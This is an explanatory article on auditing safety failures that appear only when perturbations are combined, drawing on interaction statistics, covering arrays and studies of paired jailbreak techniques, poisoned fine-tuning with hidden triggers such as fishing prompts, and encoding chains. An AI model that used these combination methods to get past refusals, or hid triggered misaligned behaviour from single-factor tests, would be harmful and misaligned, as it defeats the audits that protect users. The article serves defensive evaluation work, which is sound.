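# Can safety behaviours that appear only under combined perturbations be audited?

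## What is a safety behaviour that appears only under combined perturbations?

An AI system can behave safely after either of two changes alone but fail when both are made together. For example, a language model might still refuse dangerous requests after a company retrains it for a new job, and the original model might still refuse them when a user asks for answers in an odd format, yet the retrained model might comply when asked for that format. Conversely, a protection may have no observable effect until another protection breaks. Both are safety behaviours that appear only under combined perturbations, and a test that changes one thing at a time will miss them.

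A perturbation is any change from a system's baseline, which is whatever configuration and kind of input the tester treats as normal. In software testing, the word mostly refers to changes in inputs. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing image and text classifiers, uses it for changes such as blur, brightness and reworded sentences. The paper gives the example of a lane-detection model that handles fog and motion blur separately but may fail when they occur together. Language models can be perturbed in more places. A tester can change the prompt, the context around it (such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions), or the sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, can change too, as can the activations, which are the numbers the model computes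 while processing an input.

A safety behaviour is something a system does to prevent harm, such as refusing a request, flagging it for a person or another program, or stopping a task midway. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find where these behaviours fail. Much of it relies on jailbreak techniques, which rewrite or frame a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack.

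*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats that rate as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a drug trial. The probability being estimated depends on which requests the tester draws, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. A person or another model judges whether each attack worked, and these judges make mistakes. A rate for the best of many attempts also measures something different from a rate for single attempts. If a tester gives two techniques more tries together than each had alone, the higher rate may come from the extra tries.

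Ablation is the equivalent for a model's internals. A researcher removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), a study of refusal in language models, does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a sum of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers set chosen features to zero and rebuild the activation without them.

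An audit is a procedure that ends in a supported claim about a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to give assurance about them. A red team can stop after finding one working attack, but an auditor also has to make claims about attacks nobody tried. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. They also warn against treating a component tested in isolation as representative of the whole system, a mistake that can lead auditors to miss behaviours that appear only under combined perturbations.

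### Hidden failures and hidden protections

Two changes that each look harmless can cause a failure when combined. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. When they asked the retrained model what to do about boredom on a road trip, it gave no misaligned answers, meaning answers that are malicious, dangerous or deceitful. When they asked about boredom on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, so a tester who asked only the ordinary questions would have passed the model.

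One change can also mask another. Training GPT-4o on insecure code (programs with security holes that the user never asked for) makes it misbehave on many subjects unrelated to programming. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful conversations into that training data, the misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%, so the ordinary conversations had hidden much of the effect from the standard test without removing it.

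The remaining pattern is a protection that acts only when another one is disabled. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give weapon designs, with a filter behind it that blocks any design the chatbot does produce. While the model refuses, the filter has nothing to block, so switching it off changes no test result. Switching off only the refusal changes no result either, because the filter then blocks the designs. Harmful text reaches the user only when both are off. Researchers look for the same arrangement among the components inside a single model, where they call a component that plays the filter's role a dormant backup.

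In both the chatbot and the model trained on fish recipes, neither perturbation causes a failure alone, but the two together do. An auditor should interpret these results in opposite ways. The recipe-trained model has a hidden failure, so passing the single tests makes it look safer than it is. In the chatbot, the single tests hide a protection by making the filter look useless, and somebody may then remove it to save money.

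### Two changes and four failure rates

Suppose a tester gives a model the same harmful requests with no changes, with change A, with change B, and with both. The model fails on 2% of the requests with no changes, 5% with A, and 6% with B. What failure rate should the tester expect with both if neither change alters the effect of the other?

One way to predict the pair's failure rate is to add the effects. A raises the 2% baseline by 3 percentage points and B raises it by 4, so the predicted rate is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9%. Another way is to multiply the risk ratios. A makes failure 2.5 times as likely and B makes it 3 times as likely, so the predicted rate is 2 × 2.5 × 3 = 15%. The interaction is the part of the pair's effect that the prediction doesn't account for. It is synergy if the pair's effect is larger than predicted, and masking if one change cancels or hides some of the other's effect.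 An observed rate of 12% would be synergy on the additive scale, by 3 points, but masking on the multiplicative scale, where it is only 0.8 of the prediction. An observed rate of 40% would be synergy on both.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses real data in which the risk of lung cancer is 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points above the additive prediction but only 0.78 times the multiplicative prediction, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. The tutorial also notes that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. A finding that two perturbations "interact" is therefore almost uninformative unless the tester names the scale.

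The additive scale is usually more useful to an auditor because it measures how many extra failures occur. VanderWeele and Knol argue similarly for public health. In their example, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers. They advise reporting both measures and, where possible, the actual risk in every cell, so that readers can use either scale. "Multiplicative" is also ambiguous, because it can mean multiplying failure rates or success rates. Arif and colleagues multiply the rates at which a classifier stays correct, so 0.9 under one perturbation and 0.8 under another predict 0.72 under both. Applied to the 2%, 5% and 6% above, with an adjustment for the 98% baseline, the same rule predicts failure on 8.9% of requests, which is close to the additive figure and well below the 15% predicted by multiplying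 failure rates.

A third criterion requires only that the pair have a larger effect than its stronger member alone. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, apply simple jailbreak techniques two at a time and count a pair as synergistic when it succeeds more often than either technique alone. They also require that both transformations survive in the final prompt, since a chain whose second step erases the first is effectively a single technique. In the example, a pair with a 7% failure rate would meet this criterion because it exceeds 6%, even though it falls short of the additive prediction. The criterion is sensible for an attacker deciding whether to add a second technique, but meeting it is only weak evidence that the two changes interact.

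None of the three shows that any individual request needs both changes to fail. VanderWeele and Knol's test for this requires the joint rate to exceed the sum of the two single rates. Requests that fail under A alone or under B alone can account for at most 5 + 6 = 11 failures in every hundred requests. If 12 fail under the pair, at least one fails under both changes together but under neither alone. If 40 fail, at least 29 do. Some of these requests might also have failed at baseline and been repaired by each single change. To rule out that all of them did, the joint rate must exceed 13%, the sum of the baseline rate and the two single rates.

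| Test | Rate the pair must exceed | Pair at 12% | Pair at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beats its stronger member | 6% | yes | yes |
| Synergy by adding effects | 9% | yes | yes |
| Some requests need both changes | 11% | yes | yes |
| Synergy by multiplying risk ratios | 15% | no (masking) | yes |

The choice of scale matters much less when neither change does anything alone, a case close to what VanderWeele and Knol call a "pure" interaction. Dubiński and colleagues give an example with all four cells. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for legitimate purposes such as teaching, and a control model on secure code. The control gave almost no misaligned answers, with or without a classroom framing in the test questions. The insecure-code model also gave almost none on plain questions, but averaged 7.1% with the classroom framing. GPT-4o with the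 same training reached only 0.3%, so a combination that matters in one model may hardly matter in a closely related one.

High failure rates also make combined effects hard to measure, because the rate has little room left to rise. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 harmful requests to three late-2025 models, each request in two languages and four time framings. GPT-5.1 failed on 38.3% of the plain English versions, 70.0% of the plain versions in Hausa, a West African language, and 83.3% of the English versions under one of the other framings. Adding the effects of Hausa and that framing predicts a failure rate of 115% for the two together, and multiplying them predicts 152%. The observed rate was 85.0%. Said and Sani describe this as compounding, but it is only one more failed request out of 60 than the framing produced in English.

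### Why single tests cannot measure an interaction

Interaction order is the number of perturbations that must be combined for an effect to appear. Arif and colleagues also assign orders to tests, where a test of order *k* applies exactly *k* perturbations and the baseline has order zero. The classroom case has order two. No test of one or two perturbations would reveal a failure of order three.

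Testing each factor alone fills three of the four cells, with rates of 2%, 5% and 6%. The fourth rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and more tests in the other three cells would not narrow that range. A tester can calculate the missing rate by assuming that the factors act independently, but checking that assumption requires testing the pair together. Arif and colleagues propose this check, using a chi-squared test to compare measured pair results with the products of the single-factor results. The number of combinations soon becomes hard to manage, so software testers reduce the number of tests with covering arrays, which are sets of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* factors occurs at least once.

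Running the pair may also fail to give an answer if the sample is too small. To distinguish 12% from the additive prediction of 9% at two standard errors, a tester needs about a thousand requests in each of the four cells, whereas sixty would be enough to distinguish 40% from it. Said and Sani report a result that suggests a hidden protection. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus responded safely to 40.0% of the plain English requests, 48.3% in Hausa and 56.7% in English with a future setting. Adding the gains predicts 65.0% for Hausa and the future setting together, but the observed figure was 76.7%. The surplus of 11.7 points is seven requests out of 60. If the four cells were independent samples, its standard error would be about 12 points, slightly more than the surplus itself, so it could easily be luck.

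### Combinations met by chance and combinations somebody looks for

Fog and motion blur can occur together on the road without anyone arranging it. The danger of such a combination depends on how often its parts coincide. Suppose A and B each appear independently in one harmful request in a hundred, so that both appear in one in ten thousand, and that requests containing both fail 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 2.07%, of which the pair contributes 0.004 percentage points. A tester who samples ordinary traffic would probably never notice the pair's effect.

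An adversary who knows about the pair uses it every time, so their failure rate is 40% on the first attempt and, if attempts are independent, 92% within five. The adversary need not be skilled. Bugnot and colleagues assume someone with ordinary access to a model who tries individually weak techniques in pairs; how often this works has to be measured. The risk from this person depends on the worst combination they can reach, which an average over typical use does little to capture. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, typical use and adversarial use call for different threat models, and a success rate estimated under one cannot be used for the other.

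The same flaw can belong to both cases. Dubiński and colleagues note that misaligned examples may get into training data by accident or be planted there deliberately, which is called poisoning. If they got in by accident, a user has to come across the cue that triggers the behaviour by chance, but someone who planted them already knows the cue.

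## How many combinations must a test cover?

Ten changes that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Software testers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. They partly addressed it by studying old faults and counting how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. If that number is nearly always small, testers can concentrate on combinations of a few conditions and ignore the rest. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, did much of this counting between 1999 and 2004.

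### How many conditions real faults needed

Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, examined devices that manufacturers had recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. The most complex failure, in a pump, needed four conditions: the patient had received a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged. Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the analysis contained enough detail to count the conditions, and only three of those involved a failure that needed more than two. Many of the other recalls gave the cause simply as "software error".

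Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, did the same for 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a scientific database that NASA was still developing. For each number of conditions, the table gives the share of faults that this many conditions were enough to trigger.

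| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo concluded from these figures that if every fault in a class of software can be triggered by a combination of at most *n* parameters, then testing all combinations of *n* parameters is about as good as testing everything. They called this "pseudoexhaustive" testing and suggested an *n* of four to six. They also wrote that nobody can know the right *n* in advance, and that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page last updated in June 2025, reports that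 nobody has since found a failure involving more than six factors.

The counts include only faults that somebody found and reported. Kuhn and Reilly point out that faults needing fewer conditions may have been easier to find. A browser fault that needed eight conditions could have gone unreported for years. Other errors made the number of conditions look too high, because the server reports often listed settings that may have had nothing to do with the fault.

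A comparison with exhaustive testing avoids this problem. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, a conference talk by Kuhn (2016), describes tests of a standard for handling the contents of web pages. NIST already had 36,626 tests, which covered every combination of the chosen values. Tests covering all pairs found 27 of the 72 failures, and tests covering all three-way combinations also found 27. A set of 1,818 tests covering all four-way combinations found all 72. A tester who stopped because three-way tests found no more failures than pairwise tests would have missed 45 of them.

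Security software looks less favourable than the four original samples. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in the NIST manual *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that a single condition triggered 17% of faults in network security software and two or fewer triggered 62%, so pairwise testing would have missed more than a third. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, argues that single-factor failures become a smaller share of the remaining failures as a product gets more testing and more users. The 2004 comparison of fielded products with products under development showed no clear trend like this. But if Kuhn is right, combined failures should make up a larger share of those left in a language model that has already been through single-technique red-teaming.

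### Covering arrays

Testers usually write a covering array as a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor they vary, such as the language of a request or the presence of a system prompt. An array of strength *t* includes every combination of values for every set of *t* factors. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) also gives each array an index, the minimum number of rows in which each combination must appear. Software testers normally use an index of one.

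If there are *k* factors with *v* values each, the number of *t*-way value combinations is C(*k*,*t*) × *v*^*t*. There are C(*k*,*t*) ways to choose *t* factors from *k*, and *v*^*t* ways to assign values to the chosen factors.

In a 2016 talk, Kuhn works through an example with ten on/off settings. There are C(10,3) = 120 ways to choose three settings, and each three have 2³ = 8 on/off patterns, which gives 960 three-way combinations. Each test sets all ten, so it covers 120 of these combinations, one for each choice of three. If no combination were repeated, 960 ÷ 120 = 8 tests would be enough. Some repetition is unavoidable with ten settings, but 13 tests cover all 960 combinations. Testing every possible combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests.

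The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *k*, where *v* is the number of values per factor, *t* is the strength (how many factors are combined at a time), and *k* is the number of factors. The number of tests therefore rises slowly with more factors but quickly with more values or higher strength. For factors with ten values each, NIST's array generator needed 2,367 tests to cover all three-way combinations of ten factors, and 3,463 for twenty. Covering all four-way combinations of twenty factors took 48,374 tests. With two values per factor, three-way coverage of twenty factors took 27 tests.

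Finding the smallest array is a hard mathematical problem. An array of 18 tests for twenty on/off factors at strength three has been known since at least 1993, but Hiess and Kampel were the first to prove that no smaller one exists, with a computation that took 12,284 hours. The difference between 18 tests and 27 doesn't matter to an auditor who sends prompts to a chatbot, but nine extra tests could be expensive if each one involves retraining a model.

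Random tests do nearly as well as covering arrays when factors have few values. According to the NIST manual, 27 random tests of twenty on/off factors cover about 97% of the three-way combinations, although it takes about 70 to cover all of them. Kuhn's 2016 talk compares how well the two methods find configurations that lock up a simulated network with 14 settings. A pairwise array of 28 tests found none. A four-way array of 752 tests found 14, while 752 random tests found between 10 and 13 on average.

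### Coverage, forbidden combinations and order

Testers can also measure the coverage of tests that were not designed as an array. They list all the *t*-way value combinations and count how many appear in at least one test. The NIST manual gives an example with four on/off factors, which have C(4,2) × 4 = 24 pair combinations. The four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 contain 19 of them, or 79%. The five missing combinations, such as the first two factors both being on, show where to add tests. Testers could measure the coverage of an existing red-teaming log in the same way, if someone recorded which changes each attempt used.

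Coverage can also help explain why machine learning models fail. In the 2023 talk, Kuhn describes models that detected aeroplanes in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. The southern training set was larger, but it lacked 12% of the feature pairs found in the northern images, while the northern set lacked only 2% of the southern pairs. This is a single comparison, and Kuhn says the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs more study.

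Some combinations are impossible. A word processor cannot make the same letter both subscript and superscript, and a tester cannot use a model in its original and its retrained form at once. If a row of an array contains an impossible combination, the tester cannot run that row and loses every other combination that appears only there. Array generators therefore accept a list of forbidden combinations and build tests that avoid them. Pairs of jailbreak techniques in which the second erases the first also belong on this list. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with one constraint and four factors, two with three values and two with two values, where nine tests cover all the allowed pairs.

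An ordinary covering array does not vary the order of events, so the NIST manual also describes sequence covering arrays, in which any *t* events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair of events, because the second test can reverse the first. An operator can connect ten devices in 3,628,800 different orders, but 14 tests include every order of any three. Forbidden orders can increase the number of tests. On one system with eight steps, a program could not open before the computer had started, and replacing the invalid tests increased the array from 12 tests to 19. Order often matters for prompts too, because applying the same two rewrites in the opposite order may give a different result. A dozen rewriting techniques make only 132 ordered pairs, few enough to test them all.

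### Making a combination occur and estimating its effect

A covering array ensures that a combination appears in the tests, but not that its contribution to the result can be measured. Statisticians measure that contribution with factorial designs, which compare outcomes across balanced sets of tests. A full factorial design runs every combination of values. Three on/off factors require eight tests, enough to estimate the effect of each factor, each pair and all three together.

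A half-fraction tests four of the eight combinations. The NIST manual includes a design with these four tests: no switches on, the first and second on, the first and third on, and the second and third on. For any two switches, each pair of values appears exactly once, so the design is also a covering array of strength two. Suppose the switches are perturbations A, B and C, and the four tests give failure rates of 20%, 60%, 20% and 20%, respectively. Two very different explanations fit those results.

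| Changes applied | Tested? | If only A and B together matter | If there is no interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | yes | 20% | 20% |
| A and B | yes | 60% | 60% |
| A and C | yes | 20% | 20% |
| B and C | yes | 20% | 20% |
| A | no | 20% | 40% |
| B | no | 20% | 40% |
| C | no | 20% | 0% |
| A, B and C | no | 60% | 40% |

In the third column, A and B do nothing alone but add 40 points together. In the fourth, A and B each add 20 points, C takes away 20, and there is no interaction. The usual estimate of C's effect is the average rate with C minus the average rate without it, which here is 20 − 40 = −20 points. If the third column is true, C has no effect and the −20 comes entirely from A and B. Statisticians call it aliasing when a design gives one number for two different effects. Running the other four tests will separate the effects, but repeating the same four will not. A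 test of A alone would be enough to choose between these two explanations.

Covering arrays stay small because they don't separate effects. Six tests can cover every pair of values of ten on/off factors, according to a formula that Hiess and Kampel cite. A tester needs at least 56 different tests to estimate the baseline, ten single effects and 45 pair effects separately, because these are 56 unknowns.

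Kuhn's 2016 talk gives a reason why software testers accept this trade. Ordinary software passes or fails, and a combination of inputs usually matters because it sends the program down a faulty path. Once a test exposes the fault, a programmer can read the code and repair it. With language models, the result of interest is often a rate that goes up or down, as it was with the crops and factories for which statisticians developed factorial designs. An auditor can use a covering array to find combinations worth examining, then run the full set of cells for those few, as the definition of an interaction requires. Arif and colleagues also note that predicting how a model will behave under untested combinations requires methods other than covering arrays.

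### Do these guarantees hold for language models?

A covering array of strength *t* guarantees that a tester will see every failure of order *t* or lower if four conditions hold, but language models can violate all four. The tester must know which factors matter, each factor must have a manageable set of values, the same test must always give the same result, and the failures must be of low order.

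Choosing which factors to test is perhaps the most serious problem. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing. A tester could cover every three-way combination of twenty sensible factors without mentioning fish. Kuhn and Reilly had a milder version of this problem in 2002. They wrote that testers must be able to list the relevant conditions from a program's specification, but then found that almost every condition in the browser reports was unique to one bug. A language model has no specification that lists the inputs that matter. Auditors can add a factor whenever red-teamers find a new kind of failure, and publish the list so that readers know which factors the coverage figure includes.

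One way around the problem is to use the network's neurons as the factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which records the combinations of neuron activity that existing tests have produced and then generates inputs to produce the missing ones. Because the list of factors comes from the network's structure, it includes every neuron. But the number of combinations means the method requires a lot of computation for large models, and Kuhn said in a 2023 talk that it is unclear how closely neuron coverage relates to whether a system can process all its inputs correctly.

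Testers of ordinary software divide a large range of values into classes and test one value from each, assuming the rest of the class behaves the same way. They can also vary properties of an input, such as its length and quotation marks. In Kuhn's 2016 talk, describing a find-and-replace function by such properties leaves 2,592 combinations, and 19 tests cover all the pairs. A red team could vary a prompt's language, format and length. But two prompts with the same properties may get different answers, as the questions about boredom on a road trip and on a fishing trip did. Testing several random examples of each value is safer than testing one, but it still can't show that the whole class behaves alike.

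The evidence for low-order failures comes from conventional programs, where a plausible explanation is that few branches depend on many variables, so few faults do either. The NIST manual reports that, of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer. This explanation does not carry over to a neural network, which runs the same code whatever the input and whose behaviour depends on its weights. Kuhn's 2023 talk lists as an open research question whether small numbers of factors also account for the failures of autonomous systems. The combined failures of language models described so far mostly needed two changes, but the researchers who found them had mostly looked at pairs.

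Masking can also make a simple failure harder to find. The guarantee for pairs assumes that if A and B cause a failure together, they do so whatever the other factors are. In an array of ten on/off factors, each factor is on in roughly half the tests, so a typical test applies about five perturbations. When A and B are both on, another perturbation may make the model refuse, or garble the request so badly that there is nothing harmful to answer. The tester then records a pass, even though A and B alone would have caused a failure. Strictly speaking, this failure has a higher order than two, because it also depends on the masking perturbation being absent.

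A tester can reduce this risk by leaving every factor outside the tested combination at baseline. For ten on/off factors, this takes 176 tests instead of 13: one with no changes, 10 with one change, 45 with two and 120 with three. That many tests may be reasonable for a chatbot, since the tester can also see directly which combination caused each failure. With fifty factors, the same approach would take 20,876 tests.

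### Repeated runs and published tests

Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, one run of each combination is not enough. The fishing question produced a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time, so a single run would have missed the problem about nine times out of ten. An auditor would need 33 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, or six runs for a combination that fails 40% of the time.

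Turning down the randomness makes answers more repeatable, but the test then covers a setting users may not have. It is better to treat each row of the array as a configuration and run a whole set of harmful requests under it. With 13 configurations and 100 requests, the auditor makes 1,300 runs and gets a failure rate for each configuration instead of a single pass or fail. Raising the index of the array also repeats each combination, and may spread the repeats over different settings of the other factors, so that one masking change is less likely to spoil every run of a combination.

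Few published studies have applied combinatorial testing to language models. When Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues wrote *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), they knew of only two earlier ones. In one, Garn and colleagues treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values, then used a pairwise set of rewritten sentences to check whether models treated equivalent wordings consistently. In the other, Perko and colleagues generated pairwise variations of medical prompts and compared the responses.

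Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether the order of the options in a multiple-choice question changes a model's answer. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but a sequence covering array needs only six tests to include every relative order of any three options. They therefore asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo each question once in its original form and six times with the options rearranged. The questions came from eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used benchmark. A question failed if the model changed its answer in any of the six variants. The failure rate was 21% in marketing, 50% in philosophy, 79% in college computer science and 98% in algebra. The model answered 88% of the marketing questions correctly in their original form, so a good score on one ordering did not mean its answers were stable.

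For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran all the other orderings. In business ethics, the six variants exposed 63 unstable questions and the full set of 23 exposed 70. Across the four subjects, the six variants exposed between 78% and 100% as many unstable questions as the full set, with about a quarter of the work.

Some of these answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to order. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the model did not always answer the same way even when the order stayed the same, and they call for research into how many repetitions such tests need. If the model departed from its original answer 5% of the time regardless of order, it would change its answer on at least one of six variants for 26% of questions, and on at least one of 23 variants for 69%. The algebra result is especially hard to interpret because the model got only 21% of the original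 questions right, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses afresh each time will almost never give the same answer seven times in a row. Asking each original question six more times without rearranging the options would have provided a baseline. If answers changed more often than that in the rearranged versions, the difference could then be evidence that order matters.

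## What happens when jailbreak techniques are combined?

Most pairs of jailbreak techniques work no better than the stronger technique alone, and many work worse. The most direct evidence comes from Bugnot and colleagues, who tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve techniques. A few pairs worked better than either technique alone, but no pair did so on every model. Researchers who have attacked newer models with combined techniques mostly report how often the combinations succeed. They rarely test each technique separately, so it is hard to tell how much combining them helped.

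### Twelve techniques, two at a time

Bugnot and colleagues combined twelve jailbreak techniques in pairs and tested them on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. The target models were DeepSeek's chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Some techniques disguise the text of a request, while others change its framing or try to argue the model out of refusing. For each pair, a separate language model rewrote the request using the first technique, then applied the second to the result. An attack counted as successful only if one automated judge classed the answer as unsafe and another found that it served the purpose of the original request.

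Most of the techniques had little effect on their own. One framing technique was much stronger than the rest and accounts for a large part of the averages.

| Model | Strongest technique | Average of the other eleven | Average of all twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 63.1% | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9% | 9.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.6% | 3.4% | 7.0% |

A pair counted as a success if traces of both techniques remained in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either technique alone. Bugnot and colleagues checked for the traces with a set of classifiers, each detecting one technique. For each model, they then excluded every pair whose techniques survived together in fewer requests than the median (134 of 520 for DeepSeek), which left about half of the 132 pairs. They calculated each remaining pair's success rate using only the requests in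 which both techniques survived. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions.

The order in which two techniques were applied had a large effect on whether traces of both remained in the prompt. When a technique that disguises individual characters came first, most pairs produced no prompts with traces of both. Techniques that change the argument around a request remained much more often, and one of them was still present alongside its partner in about 420 of the 520 requests on average. Order also affected success. Pairs that included the strongest technique did better in one order than in the other, but in both orders they generally did worse than that technique alone.

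Some pairs failed even though both techniques survived. Bugnot and colleagues describe pairs that combine a technique that tries to override the model's instructions with one of four that disguise or reword the request. Both techniques survived in an average of 338 requests, yet the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time. The four disguising and rewording techniques averaged a 5.1% success rate alone across the three models, so adding the override technique seems to have cancelled most of their effect. This masking makes covering arrays riskier for testing chatbots, because each row usually applies several techniques at once.

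Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair of jailbreak techniques beat both of its members on all three models. One of their tables seems to contradict this by marking a pair as a gain on every model. That pair includes the strongest technique, so the table probably records a gain over the weaker member only.

### How the method may bias the result

The success rate for a pair comes only from the requests in which both techniques survived, while the rate for a single technique comes from all 520, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose a technique succeeds on 20% of all the requests, but on 40% of the 134 in which it can be combined with a second technique, perhaps because the rewriting model handles milder requests more faithfully. If the pair succeeds on 30% of those 134, it appears to do 10 points better than the single technique, even though adding the second technique lowered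 the success rate on those requests by 10 points.

The error probably favours pairs, because the single rates include any requests where the rewriting model failed to apply the technique properly, while the pair rates leave them out. It could instead favour single techniques if the surviving requests are harder than average. Comparing all three attacks on the same set of requests would remove most of the problem.

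Some pairs probably also beat both of their members by luck, because any margin counts. On DeepSeek, two of the techniques each succeeded on two of 520 requests (0.4%). If a pair of such techniques survived in 135 requests, a single success would give it a rate of 0.7%, higher than either member's. Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests. Still, luck can't explain the main result. If every remaining pair were exactly as good as its stronger member, chance would put about half of them, or 33, above it. Only 7 to 18 were above it, so most of the pairs really were worse.

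Setting aside the less durable pairs, by contrast, lowers the headline figure, because those pairs stay in the denominator of 132 but can't count as successes. As a share of the remaining pairs, the figure rises from 5 to 14% to roughly 10 to 28%. The lower range is better for estimating the chances of someone who picks a pair blindly, since they may pick a less durable one, while the higher range shows how often two techniques help each other once both are present.

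The survival classifiers were right 91.7% of the time on a hand-labelled sample. If their errors are independent, at least one of the two checks is wrong for about one prompt in six. Some prompts counted as combining two techniques may therefore contain only one, which would pull the pair's rate towards that technique's own rate and make both synergy and masking look smaller than they are.

Bugnot and colleagues chose older models because newer ones might block all the weak techniques and leave nothing to compare. The success rates they report are therefore too high to describe the best-protected models of 2026. The effect on the share of synergistic pairs is less clear. A well-protected model may refuse requests that combine two techniques as reliably as requests that use either one alone, which would lower the share. But a more capable model might raise the share by answering twice-rewritten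 requests that an older model may fail to interpret.

The experiments also combined at most two techniques, and the attacker never changed approach after seeing an answer, so Bugnot and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the threat. That is reasonable for the best attack an adversary could find, since longer chains and second tries only add options. But longer chains wouldn't necessarily succeed more often, because each extra rewrite could erase an earlier one. The average chain of four might do worse than the average pair even if the best chain of four did better than any pair.

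Finally, average success rates can't show whether a pair of techniques works on requests where each technique fails alone. One technique might succeed on 100 requests and a pair containing it on only 60, but those 60 could include 20 on which both techniques failed individually. Bugnot and colleagues would count this pair as a failure, but it would be useful to an attacker who had already tried the single techniques. Publishing the result for each request would let others check for such cases.

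### More techniques or more attempts?

Testing many combinations means making many attempts, and the effect of the extra attempts can look like synergy. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) is a useful comparison, although the models it tested are now old. Huang built random chains from 20 text encodings that a program can reverse, and tried up to 25 chains on each of 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A request counted as broken if any chain produced an unsafe answer. The attack broke 83.8% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88.1% on GPT-4o and 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus.

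One random chain had a low success rate, so most of the attack's strength came from repetition. If every chain had the same independent chance of breaking every request, a chance of about 8% would be enough to break 88% of requests in 25 attempts. Huang tried the 20 encodings one at a time and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. This did about as well as the random chains with a similar number of attempts. Chaining therefore didn't make the average attack noticeably stronger, but it gave the attacker thousands more attacks to try after the original 20 ran out. That could matter a lot against a developer who blocks known encodings one by one.

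Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of safe answers unsafe, an attack that fails 25 times still has a 22% chance of counting as a success. Huang's judge was a single prompted model, GPT-4o mini, so the rates for 25 attempts may be somewhat too high. The comparison between single and chained encodings is more reliable because both made many attempts.

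### Stacked jailbreaks on newer models

Researchers at Anthropic have compared simple and stacked jailbreaks on more recent models, but their aim was to measure the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Its catalogue lists one mechanism for 11 of the jailbreaks, two for 12 and three for 5. The researchers applied them to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and measured how much worse the models became at answering harmless science questions.

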